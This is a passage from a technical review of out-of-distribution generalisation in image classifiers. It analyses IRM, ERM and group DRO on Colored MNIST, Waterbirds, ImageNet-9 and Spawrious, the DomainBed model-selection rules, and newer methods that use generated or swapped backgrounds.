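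Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could calculate the best predictors exactly. With labels coded as +1 and −1, ERM outputs ±0.89 when the bits agree. When they conflict, it outputs ±0.31, with the sign matching the colour. Its loss in the test environment, measured as half the squared error, is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs 0 and 0.375 for the best predictor based on shape.

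### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

Because of the flips in step 2, even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would rely on colour. Without them, shape would predict the label every time, and colour still only 85% of the time on the pooled training data. The only obstacle for ERM would be that colour is easier to learn, as with the cows.

The change happens when 15% of the labels are flipped, because shape and colour are then equally accurate on the pooled data. Kamath and colleagues also studied a version on the other side of this point, with 10% of the labels flipped and colours that disagree with the label 20% and 25% of the time. There, ERM follows the shape whenever shape and colour conflict, so its answers remain 90% correct after the colours reverse, although it is then too confident in some wrong answers and not confident enough in some right ones. This version is also a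 counterexample to IRMv1. A small change in two numbers thus turns a task that ERM fails into one that it passes. These results don't show whether natural data contain this much label noise.

The order of the steps matters too. The colour copies the label after the flip, so it carries information about which labels were flipped that the shape does not. If the colour copied the preliminary label instead, with the same error rates, it would match the final label 65% and 70% of the time and would add nothing for a model that could already recognise the digit. Colored MNIST therefore has the structure of the three-variable chain, in which shape causes the label and the label causes colour.

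### The original result

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on the two training environments. For comparison, they also applied ERM to greyscale versions of the images. They reported averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

| | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
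| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM does far worse than guessing at test. Its test accuracy is what one would expect from a model that follows the shape in about one in nine cases where shape and colour point to different labels. Its training accuracy is higher than the 85% expected from the best rule based on digit and colour, so the network probably memorised some of the flipped labels.

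IRM recovers most of the lost accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the greyscale model outperforms it "only slightly", though the gap of six points is more than twice IRM's standard deviation. IRM is also four points more accurate in training than in testing, which suggests that it still uses colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the share of positive labels against the network's output and found that the curves for different environments separate at extreme outputs, where there are few examples for estimating the difference.

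They also concede that matching feature distributions class by class could in principle solve the task equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each label never change. A good score on Colored MNIST is therefore not evidence that IRM is better than methods that do this.

IRM also does not succeed on every task with coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a variant with two colours per label and tests the published IRM code on it, using two different divisions into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, while a greyscale model worked perfectly.

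### What someone had to tune

The settings behind the 66.9% came from a random search over 50 trials. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses them to test another method, lists a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 91,257.18613115903 and a penalty that takes full effect only after 190 of 501 passes over the data. Ranking settings by accuracy in the training environments would not have favoured these, because IRM scores 71% there and ERM scores 87%. The search almost certainly used results from the test environment to select them.

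The two-bit version shows why the penalty weight matters. Over the two training environments, ERM's predictor has a total loss of 0.44 and the shape predictor 0.75. The IRMv1 penalty is about 0.0036 for ERM's predictor and zero for the shape predictor. The shape predictor therefore does better than ERM's on the penalised objective only if $\lambda$ is larger than about 87. Below that, IRMv1 gives a model that uses colour. Kamath and colleagues confirm that when the penalty becomes a strict constraint, the solution on these environments is the shape rule, so a large enough weight does give the right answer.

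The result also depends on the network's starting weights. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), compared networks that started from random weights with networks that had first trained for a while with ERM. IRM's test accuracy was 52.5% from random weights and 69.7% after ERM training, close to the 72.1% of a greyscale model. V-REx, which penalises differences in average error between environments, rose from 55.2% to 71.6%.

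A network that has learned nothing useful should score near 50%. As on the chain, always predicting 0 brings the IRMv1 penalty to zero, so a heavy penalty from the first step probably pushes the network towards that rule. A network that has already learned something about shape and colour can instead stop using colour. But *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the objectives of IRMv1, V-REx and a third method on the two-bit task and finds that they often increase along the path from ERM's solution to the invariant one. Starting from ERM therefore helps but does not guarantee success, and the length of the ERM phase is another setting to choose.

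### DomainBed and its three selection rules

*Model selection* is the rule by which experimenters choose training settings and the final model, including which data the rule may look at. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers on OOD generalisation used different rules or did not state theirs. Both had helped to invent IRM. They built DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method on the same datasets with the same number of attempts at tuning, and compared three rules:

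- *Training-environment validation.* Set aside part of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- *Leave-one-environment-out validation.* Train with the same settings several times, leaving out a different training environment each time, and measure accuracy on the one left out. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training environments.
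- *Test-environment validation*, which they call the oracle. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment.

The first release compared nine methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

Under training-environment validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, compared with 67.2% for the best of the other eight methods and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any validation rule they used. Their ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets where they compared them. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data,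 and say the other methods might gain from the same improvements.

This finding is good evidence that the specialised methods of 2020 offered little on these datasets, but it provides less evidence about correlation shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven datasets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. The exception is Colored MNIST, where the choice of rule makes a large difference.

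### Why validation on the training environments selects colour

DomainBed tests on each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn and trains on the other two. The table shows the test accuracies of ERM and IRM in per cent. The column headings show how often the colour matches the label in the test environment.

| Selection rule | Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
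| Training environments | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training environments | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave one out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test environment | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

The column headed 10% is the original task. With training-environment validation, IRM scores 10.1% on it, and the other methods in DomainBed also score between 10.0% and 10.5%.

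The reason is simple arithmetic. As in the unit tests, the validation images keep the spurious link intact, so a perfect colour rule scores 85% on them and a perfect shape rule 75%. Consider a model that reads digits perfectly and follows the colour in a share $t$ of conflicts. Its expected accuracies, in per cent, are

$$\text{validation} = 75 + 10\,t, \qquad \text{test} = 75 - 65\,t$$

For each point gained in validation accuracy, test accuracy falls by six and a half points. If any of the 20 combinations of settings produces a model that uses colour, the rule will choose it over a model that uses shape. IRM produces a colour-based model when its penalty is small or applied late. Under test-environment validation, the search found IRM settings with an accuracy of 65.2%, but training-environment validation would reject such a model. The 10.1% therefore does not mean that IRM failed to produce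 a better model.

Leave-one-environment-out validation fails on the original task for the same reason. It trains on one of the two training environments and validates on the other, and colour predicts the label well in both. In the other two columns, it fails for a different reason. In the column headed 90%, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% of the time in the other. A model trained only on the first learns to follow the colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A model trained only on the second learns the reverse and is right 20% of the time on the first. A network that learns nothing scores 50% on both. The rule therefore favours settings under which the network hardly learns, which probably explains why so many of its scores are close to 50%.

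### One reversed environment, and two ways to summarise

Under training-environment validation, ERM scores about 73% in the first two columns, nearly as much as an invariant model could, although it has no mechanism for finding invariant features. It does this well because the training data in these columns include the reversed environment. If the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, it matches 50% of the time in the pooled data, so colour doesn't help predict the label there and ERM learns to use the shape. With 80% and 10%, the pooled figure is 45%, and shape still predicts the label much better than colour does.

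One environment with reversed colours therefore does for ERM what IRM's penalty was designed to do. As a result, two of DomainBed's three test cases hardly measure resistance to a spurious feature, yet the average combines them with the one that does. ERM scores 73% in two environments and 10% in the third, so its average of 52.0% misleadingly resembles the score of a model that guesses.

Under test-environment validation, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on average, but the difference is clearer in the worst environment, the reversed one, where it is 35.2 points. Averaged over all seven datasets in DomainBed, the difference shrinks to 0.3 points (69.2% against 68.9%), partly because IRM does worse than ERM on several of the others.

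A method can also raise its average by using colour. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reprints a longer list of DomainBed results under training-environment validation. Among the older methods, ARM has the highest average, 56.2% compared with 52.0% for IRM. Its lead comes from scores of 82.0% and 76.5% in the environments where colour usually matches the label. Both scores are higher than shape alone allows, so ARM must be using the colour. In the reversed environment, it scores 10.2%, the same as IRM.

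Some researchers therefore report the minimum. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) lists the mean, standard deviation and minimum over environments. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) draws ten values of the colour probability at random between 0 and 1 and reports the worst accuracy among the ten resulting environments. This measure is closer to the worst-case risk that Arjovsky and colleagues set out to minimise. A rule that uses only colour has an expected score of about 9%, almost the same as in the original test, but the score varies with the draw. A rule that uses only shape would still score 75%, apart from sampling error.

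### The dispute over looking at the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject test-environment validation as a way to compare methods, because someone with labelled test data could train on them. When they report scores chosen this way, they evaluate each of the 20 combinations of settings on the test environment only once and do not stop training early when the test score happens to be high. They ask researchers to mark such results clearly, and they consider a method incomplete if it has no rule of its own for choosing settings.

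For Colored MNIST, however, Robey writes that test-environment validation is the standard, in a thesis chapter based on a 2022 paper he wrote with Cian Eastwood and others. He adds that the experimenters also chose the ranges of settings to search "by peeking at test-domain performance", as earlier work had done. He describes this as "not ideal" but "quite difficult to avoid" on Colored MNIST. The test environment thus influenced the result through both the ranges and the choice of settings within them.

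EQRM, one of the methods in that chapter, shows how far such tuning can go. It minimises the level of error that a model is expected to stay below in a share $\alpha$ of environments. One advertised advantage is that $\alpha$ is easy to interpret, so someone who wants a model to work in 90% of environments sets it to 0.9. On DomainBed's datasets, the experimenters drew $\alpha$ from between 0.5 and 0.99. On Colored MNIST, they searched from $1 - e^{-100}$ to $1 - e^{-1000}$, and the second number differs from 1 only after more than 400 decimal places. Nobody would choose that number by asking how often a model should work, and two training environments could not justify it, so at such values $\alpha$ is just another penalty weight.

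The best defence of looking at test data when choosing settings is that the training data cannot show whether the colour rule or the shape rule will do better in a new environment. They are as compatible with an environment where the colour matches the label 95% of the time as with one where the colour is unreliable. In the first, the colour rule would score 95% and the shape rule 75%. Someone who prefers the shape rule must therefore have a reason beyond the training accuracies to expect the colour to become unreliable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make nearly the same point, arguing that choosing settings always requires an untestable assumption about how test data relate to training data.

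Both sides accept that some outside knowledge is necessary, but they disagree about whether it may come from the test itself. I find the stricter view, that it may not, more convincing because even a single look at the test reveals so much. Among 20 labelled images from the test environment, the colour rule would get about 2 right and the shape rule about 15. That is enough to learn that colour is unreliable, which an invariance method is supposed to work out from the difference between 80% and 90%. A researcher can instead state an assumption in advance, for example that a relation which varies in training will vary more later, and the test can then prove that assumption wrong.

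Scores from test-environment validation are still useful. ERM was tuned with the same access to the test environment and reached only 30.0%, which is worse than guessing. IRM's 65.2% is therefore evidence that its penalty can lead a network to rely mainly on shape, though not that someone could have found the right settings without test data.

### Choosing settings without test data

Training-environment validation pools the validation images from all training environments, which discards the information that Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to keep when they objected to shuffling. Another option is to measure accuracy in each environment separately. The colour rule's accuracy would then change from 80% to 90% between environments, while the shape rule's would stay at 75%. A ten-point difference is easy to see with a few thousand validation images per environment. Choosing the model with the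 most stable accuracy would not be enough, because a model that guesses is perfectly stable at 50%. A workable rule would have to require both stability and some minimum accuracy, and someone would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two earlier proposals for choosing settings. The first is to use settings that work well across the environments of another dataset, which depends on how similar the datasets are. The second is to compare settings by the value of the method's own training objective. But a smaller penalty weight $\lambda$ lowers the minimum of the penalised objective, so this comparison would favour having no penalty at all. TCRI has its own rule. The method learns two representations that should be independent of each other given the label, and its inventors choose the model with the lowest measured dependence between them.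 They say the results leave room for improvement.

Researchers can also build the assumption about the shift into the method, so that few or none of its settings lead to a colour rule. Robey's thesis describes one such method, MBDG, which learns to transform images from one training environment into the style of another. On Colored MNIST, the transformation turned a red 5 into a green 5, and MBDG required the classifier to give both the same label. With settings chosen by leave-one-environment-out validation, it scored 63.5% in the reversed environment, where most of the other methods scored about 10%. Requiring the same label after a colour change builds in the assumption that colour does not matter. DomainBed forbids data augmentation based on this assumption on Colored MNIST, but routinely turns a tenth of the training images grey when the data are photographs.

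Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report the best result so far under the stricter rule. Their method, causal robust optimization (CRO), trains a learner against an adversary. The adversary alters the network's internal representation of the images to construct new environments that are plausible given the training data, and the learner minimises its error in the worst of them. With settings chosen by training-environment validation, CRO scored 76.0% in the reversed environment, compared with 9.8% to 10.5% for the 14 methods in the reprinted list.

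That is one point above the 75% ceiling for a model based on shape. With a standard error of 0.7 over three runs, luck could explain the excess, but their plot of the errors of CRO models saved during training suggests a different explanation. When they test on the reversed environment, many of these models have errors of 0.35 to 0.42 in the training environments and 0.22 to 0.30 in the test environment. A model based on shape would have the same error in both, 0.25 at best. A model that does better after the colours reverse is probably linking colours to labels in the opposite way from its training data.

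Jalaldoust and Bareinboim instead conclude that the learner has settled on the shape. If the selected models resemble those in the plot, CRO does so well partly because its models are suited to a reversal, which the test contains. The same models would do worse than a greyscale network if the colours behaved as they did in training. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that was not built around a reversed cue, CRO averages 84.6% and ERM 85.5%.

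## Pasted and generated images with chosen backgrounds

Changing the background of a photograph is harder than changing the colour of a digit, which takes one line of code, because the animal must first be separated from the background. Researchers either cut animals out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds, or prompt a text-to-image model for an animal in a given place. Both techniques can produce any number of images of cows on beaches, but both change more than the background.

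### Waterbirds

The best-known pasted dataset is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took birds from CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with a mask marking each bird's pixels, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places collection. The backgrounds show either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds, which are all the remaining species.

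In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so there are four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly. Land is the more informative background because there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Landbirds make up 98% of the birds on land, while waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water.

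In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. This removes the link between bird and background without reversing it. If waterbirds are as common in the test set as in the training set, the correlation shift is about 0.35, less than half that of Colored MNIST, and the diversity shift is 0. The even split also provides enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. But researchers then tune their methods on validation data in which the background does not predict the class, much as in DomainBed's test-environment validation. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that validation data would normally be as skewed as the training data, and that tuning would be harder and noisier as a result.

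The usual score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy that weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the average training loss of whichever group has the highest:

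$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$. In terms of the worst-case risk of Arjovsky and colleagues, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture is always a single group. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the test examples.

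In the three-variable chain, no weighting of the two environments could stop a learner from using the spurious variable. Weighting works better here because the groups include birds on the less common background for their kind. If all four groups have equal weight, each kind of bird appears equally often against land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. They compared ordinary settings with two ways of keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

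| | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, 300 passes over the data | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Stopped after one pass | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

Average test accuracy was between 93% and 98% in all six cases. After one pass through the training data, the ERM network classified its worst group almost entirely by the background. After 300 passes, it had memorised the exceptions in the training set, but this only partly helped it classify new ones. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has little to improve. When the settings prevent a perfect fit, group DRO avoids ERM's low accuracy on the rare groups.

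Without this extra regularisation, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% on photographs of faces, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds with standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO does no better than ERM without the regularisation therefore holds for the faces but not for Waterbirds.

Group DRO also needs the exceptions to be in the training data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed the 240 training images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO and from 74.9% to 33.4% for ERM. With only two groups left, each kind of bird appears on only one background, so no weighting of the groups can break the link between bird and background.

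### Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary photographs

Waterbirds shows what a network learns from data that someone has deliberately biased. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, asked how far classifiers trained on ordinary photographs rely on backgrounds. They took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted them into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They then made seven altered versions of this set, called ImageNet-9:

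| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with copies of a background strip | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

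Networks trained on the three versions without objects classified about 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ImageNet therefore contain a lot of information about the class. To find out whether networks use this information when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The difference, which they call the BG-gap, was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes.

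Mixed-Same is a control for the effects of cutting and pasting. The cut-outs in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand have the same kinds of rough edges and traces of the old background, so these flaws should largely cancel when the two are compared. For the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 21 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, although the new background still came from the right class. In each network this fall was larger than the BG-gap. Part of it may come from mismatches within a class, such as a sparrow on a heron's lake, but cutting and pasting probably causes some of it. If Mixed-Rand were compared directly with the originals, the whole loss of accuracy would be attributed to the background.

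The most quoted result from this work is that, for 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. An object counts towards this figure even if only one of the many backgrounds tried had that effect. Even the most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify at most 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background gives no information about the class. It scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next than a network trained on the original images, but it did worse on the original images themselves. The background helps with classification in those images, so this is the same trade-off as in the chain.

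### Spawrious

By 2023, Waterbirds was becoming too easy. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, point out that group DRO, with an adjustment for group size, had reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%. They wanted a benchmark with photorealistic images, more than two classes, classes that resemble each other but vary internally, detailed backgrounds, several training environments, and several levels of difficulty.

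Their classes are four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador), and their backgrounds are six places (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They filled in a prompt with a breed, place, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. A second model captioned each image, and they kept only images whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". This left about 152,000 images.

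In the *one-to-one* tasks, each breed has its own usual background. In the first training environment of the O2O-Hard task, each of the four breeds appears with probability 1/4. A dog is shown against its breed's usual background with probability 0.97 and on a beach with probability 0.03. The usual backgrounds are jungle for bulldogs, mountain for dachshunds, snow for labradors and desert for corgis. In the second environment, the probabilities of the usual background and the beach are 0.87 and 0.13.

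In the test set, each breed appears against a single background, one that was paired with a different breed in training. Bulldogs are in the mountains, dachshunds in the snow, labradors in the desert and corgis in the jungle. A classifier that relies only on the background therefore gets every test image wrong. The ERM network's mistakes fit this pattern. For example, it classified bulldogs in the mountains as dachshunds.

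The change from 97% to 87% does not help IRM identify the place as spurious, although Lynch and colleagues expected it to help methods of this kind. The probability of each breed given the place is the same in both environments. A jungle always means a bulldog, and a beach means each breed with a probability of 1/4. Only the frequency of the places changes. The place therefore meets IRM's condition exactly, which gives IRM no basis for discarding it. Methods that require features to have the same distribution in every environment can use the change, since beaches are more than four times as common in the second environment.

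In the *many-to-many* tasks, each pair of breeds shares two places. In M2M-Hard, bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches in the first training environment and in snow in the second, while labradors and corgis are in the mountains and then in the desert. At test, the two pairs swap places. In training, the place identifies the pair without error but does not help distinguish the two breeds within it. A network could therefore use the place to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose the breed within that pair. Such a network would have perfect training accuracy and get every test image wrong.

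The following test accuracies, in per cent, are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL and CausIRL both penalise differences between the environments' feature distributions.

| | O2O-Easy | O2O-Hard | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 71.3 | 58.7 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 74.9 | 60.9 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 80.4 | 68.9 |

All of them scored 98% to 99% on new images from the training distribution. Two methods that match distributions did best, as one would expect from the tree, and IRM stayed close to ERM. But another such method, MMD-AAE, had the highest average over the six tasks with a smaller network and nearly the lowest with this one, so the signal alone does not guarantee success.

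Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did, with no basis in theory, and the order changes with the network. With the ResNet-50, ERM scored 53.1% on M2M-Medium, lower than its score on M2M-Hard.

The ERM baseline has also risen. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report 77.4% for ERM on M2M-Hard, more than any method reached in 2023. It is hard to say what caused the gain, because they used newer pretrained weights and a stopping rule that takes worst-group accuracy into account, and they describe the task with different places from the original. Their own method, which trains a second network to recognise the place and penalises the first for relying on the same regions of the image, scored 82.2%, with a reported spread of 3.9 points.

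### What changes along with the background

Waterbirds controls which bird goes with which background, but not the edge of the cut-out. Every image contains a cut-out, so the presence of an edge does not separate the classes. But a mask that is slightly too wide includes a rim of the original photograph, and a gull's rim is more likely to show sea than a woodpecker's. A network could pass the test by using these rims to classify waterbirds on land correctly, without having learned the bird's shape. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this problem in their test set by removing cut-outs that kept much of the old background.

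Some of these flaws can be measured. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) moves objects within a picture and takes the ratio of how sharply the brightness changes in a thin ring around the object before and after the move. A ratio near 1 means that pasting added no visible seam. One could compute the same ratio for Waterbirds, since the original photographs exist, but it would not measure whether the rim predicts the class.

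Light causes a similar problem. A seabird pasted into a bamboo forest keeps the light of the open sea. In a generated picture the light usually fits, because the model draws the dog and the place together, but the place may then leave marks on the dog, such as the bluish light of snow on its fur. A network that used only the dog's pixels could still infer the place from these marks, and penalising it for using background pixels, as Medina and colleagues do, would not prevent this.

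An object's size can also reveal its class. Xiao and colleagues took a network trained on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on images with the whole rectangle around the object removed. It was right about 23% of the time, roughly twice chance, and they suspect that it used the size of the missing rectangle. An object's appearance is also hard to destroy. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) covered the birds in heavy random noise, but their outlines remained visible.

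Some CUB photographs are labelled with the wrong species. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version of the dataset, which leaves out 119 images because the bird belongs to none of the 200 species. Most labelling errors probably do not matter for Waterbirds, since mistaking one gull species for another does not change whether the bird is labelled a waterbird.

A more serious error may have come from sorting the species into two classes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a table of the CUB species that marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three are landbirds by the rule that Sagawa and colleagues state, and the same table marks the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird. The likely cause is that "Eastern" and "Western" contain "tern", and terns are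 on the list of seabirds, so a program that searched the names for "tern" would mark these three species as waterbirds.

The table may not reproduce the labels in Waterbirds. If it does, and the species have similar numbers of images, about 6% of the "waterbirds" are landbirds. A network could learn these exceptions from the training data, since the mistake is consistent. But a network that correctly learned what a waterbird looks like would lose about six points of accuracy in both waterbird groups, and differences of a point or two between methods that score above 90% would mean little.

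Spawrious has a different labelling problem, because each image's label is a word in the prompt that generated it. A caption that contains "dog" does not confirm that the dog is a corgi. High accuracy on the training distribution offers some reassurance. In M2M-Hard, the background cannot separate bulldogs from dachshunds, so a network that scores 98% must be using something else in the picture. That may be the dog itself, or it may be a detail that the image generator tends to produce with one breed, such as a collar or a camera angle. If the test images share that detail, the network can score well without recognising the breed.

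Flaws in the generated images could also lower a network's score. Every test image in Spawrious shows a combination of breed and place that is absent from training. If Stable Diffusion draws dachshunds in snow badly, the resulting low score could be mistaken for evidence that the network relies on the background. A network trained on all breeds in all places, like the Oracle in the unit tests, would show how much accuracy the images allow.

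### Generated backgrounds in training

Flaws in generated pictures directly affect the score when the pictures are used for testing, but in training they matter only if they make the network worse on the test images, which can be left unaltered. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used generated pictures for testing, producing 3,880 images with Stable Diffusion at a cost of about $310 to check suspected spurious correlations in vision-language models. Much of the recent work on Waterbirds instead uses new backgrounds for training.

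Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small network to find the bird, using 287 images in which someone has marked the parts that show it. It then cuts every bird out of the training images, fills the holes with an inpainting model, and pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. When the original training data had no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for the next-best method.

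This is a large improvement, but the benchmark favours the method. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and AutoBackSwap does the same to the training data. Its training images therefore resemble the test images in their edges and mismatched light as well as in their mix of backgrounds. A bird in a real photograph casts shadows and reflections and would be harder to cut out.

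Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the bird's pixels in each training image and use an image generator to draw four new backgrounds from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They first train the network to give two versions of the same bird similar internal representations and to separate different images, then train it with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on the original test images was 92.5%.

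Without the step that compares versions of the same bird, the method scored 89.6%. That is below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for group DRO without generated images, so adding the pictures did not help by itself. The full method is only 0.1 points ahead of the best earlier method in their comparison, well within the variation between runs.

Xiao and colleagues avoided neural inpainting because the model's associations could reintroduce the class into the background, for example by filling a hole in a flower with an insect. Yadav and colleagues use a generator that receives the bird as part of its input, so it might add a pond around a duck even when the prompt specifies a forest. Roder and Schweighofer's inpainting model receives only the background, and they found that scrambled pixels often worked nearly as well as its output.

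Two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds form an *invariant pair*: they differ, ideally, only in what the prediction should ignore. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen had already penalised differences in prediction between images of the same object. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use the pairs before training the classifier. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that a fixed pretrained network computes from image $x$. For $k$ pairs $(x_j, x_j')$, GRIT computes

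$$\delta_j = \phi(x_j) - \phi(x_j'), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j \delta_j^{\top}$$

It then finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most (the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$), removes them from all features, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. Suppose there are only two features, one for the animal and one for the background, and each pair shows the same cow on grass and on sand. The two images in a pair differ only in the background feature, so GRIT removes it and the classifier has to use the animal.

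Real pairs are imperfect because a new background can also change the animal's edges or lighting. Bai and colleagues prove that the leading directions are the unwanted ones if $\Sigma$ does not mix them with wanted directions and the pairs vary more in every unwanted direction than in any wanted one. The additional error from noise in the pairs shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ once there are more pairs than features.

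On versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds with such pairs, GRIT improved the average accuracy of all eight training methods that Bai and colleagues combined it with. It also beat a penalty on differences in prediction in 15 of 16 comparisons. But more pairs of the same kind do not help with a feature that never varies within them. In UrbanCars, another image benchmark, the background and an object near the car are both spurious features. Combining pairs that changed the background with pairs that changed the object gave a higher worst-group accuracy than either kind alone. Likewise, pairs that only exchange grass for sand may not help a classifier with snow.

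## When the training environments reveal the invariant rule

In Example 3 of the unit tests, several spurious rules looked invariant across the three environments, so no method could have passed the test. Whether training data identify the right rule depends on the number of environments, how much they differ, which criterion the method applies, and whether the invariant feature fully determines the label.

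### Counting environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear problems, in which the label is a linear function of some hidden invariant variables plus noise, and a linear map can recover those variables from the $d$ numbers the learner sees per example. A representation of rank $r$ keeps $r$ independent combinations of these inputs. If the same classifier on top of it is optimal in more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, it is optimal in every environment. The training environments must also be in "linear general position", a condition that excludes redundant environments and that almost every random choice meets.

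With ten inputs and $r = 5$, the guarantee requires more than seven environments. For the three-variable chain, where $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, it requires more than three, although two already eliminate every rule except the invariant one and the useless one. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem "pessimistic" and expect two environments to be enough in many problems.

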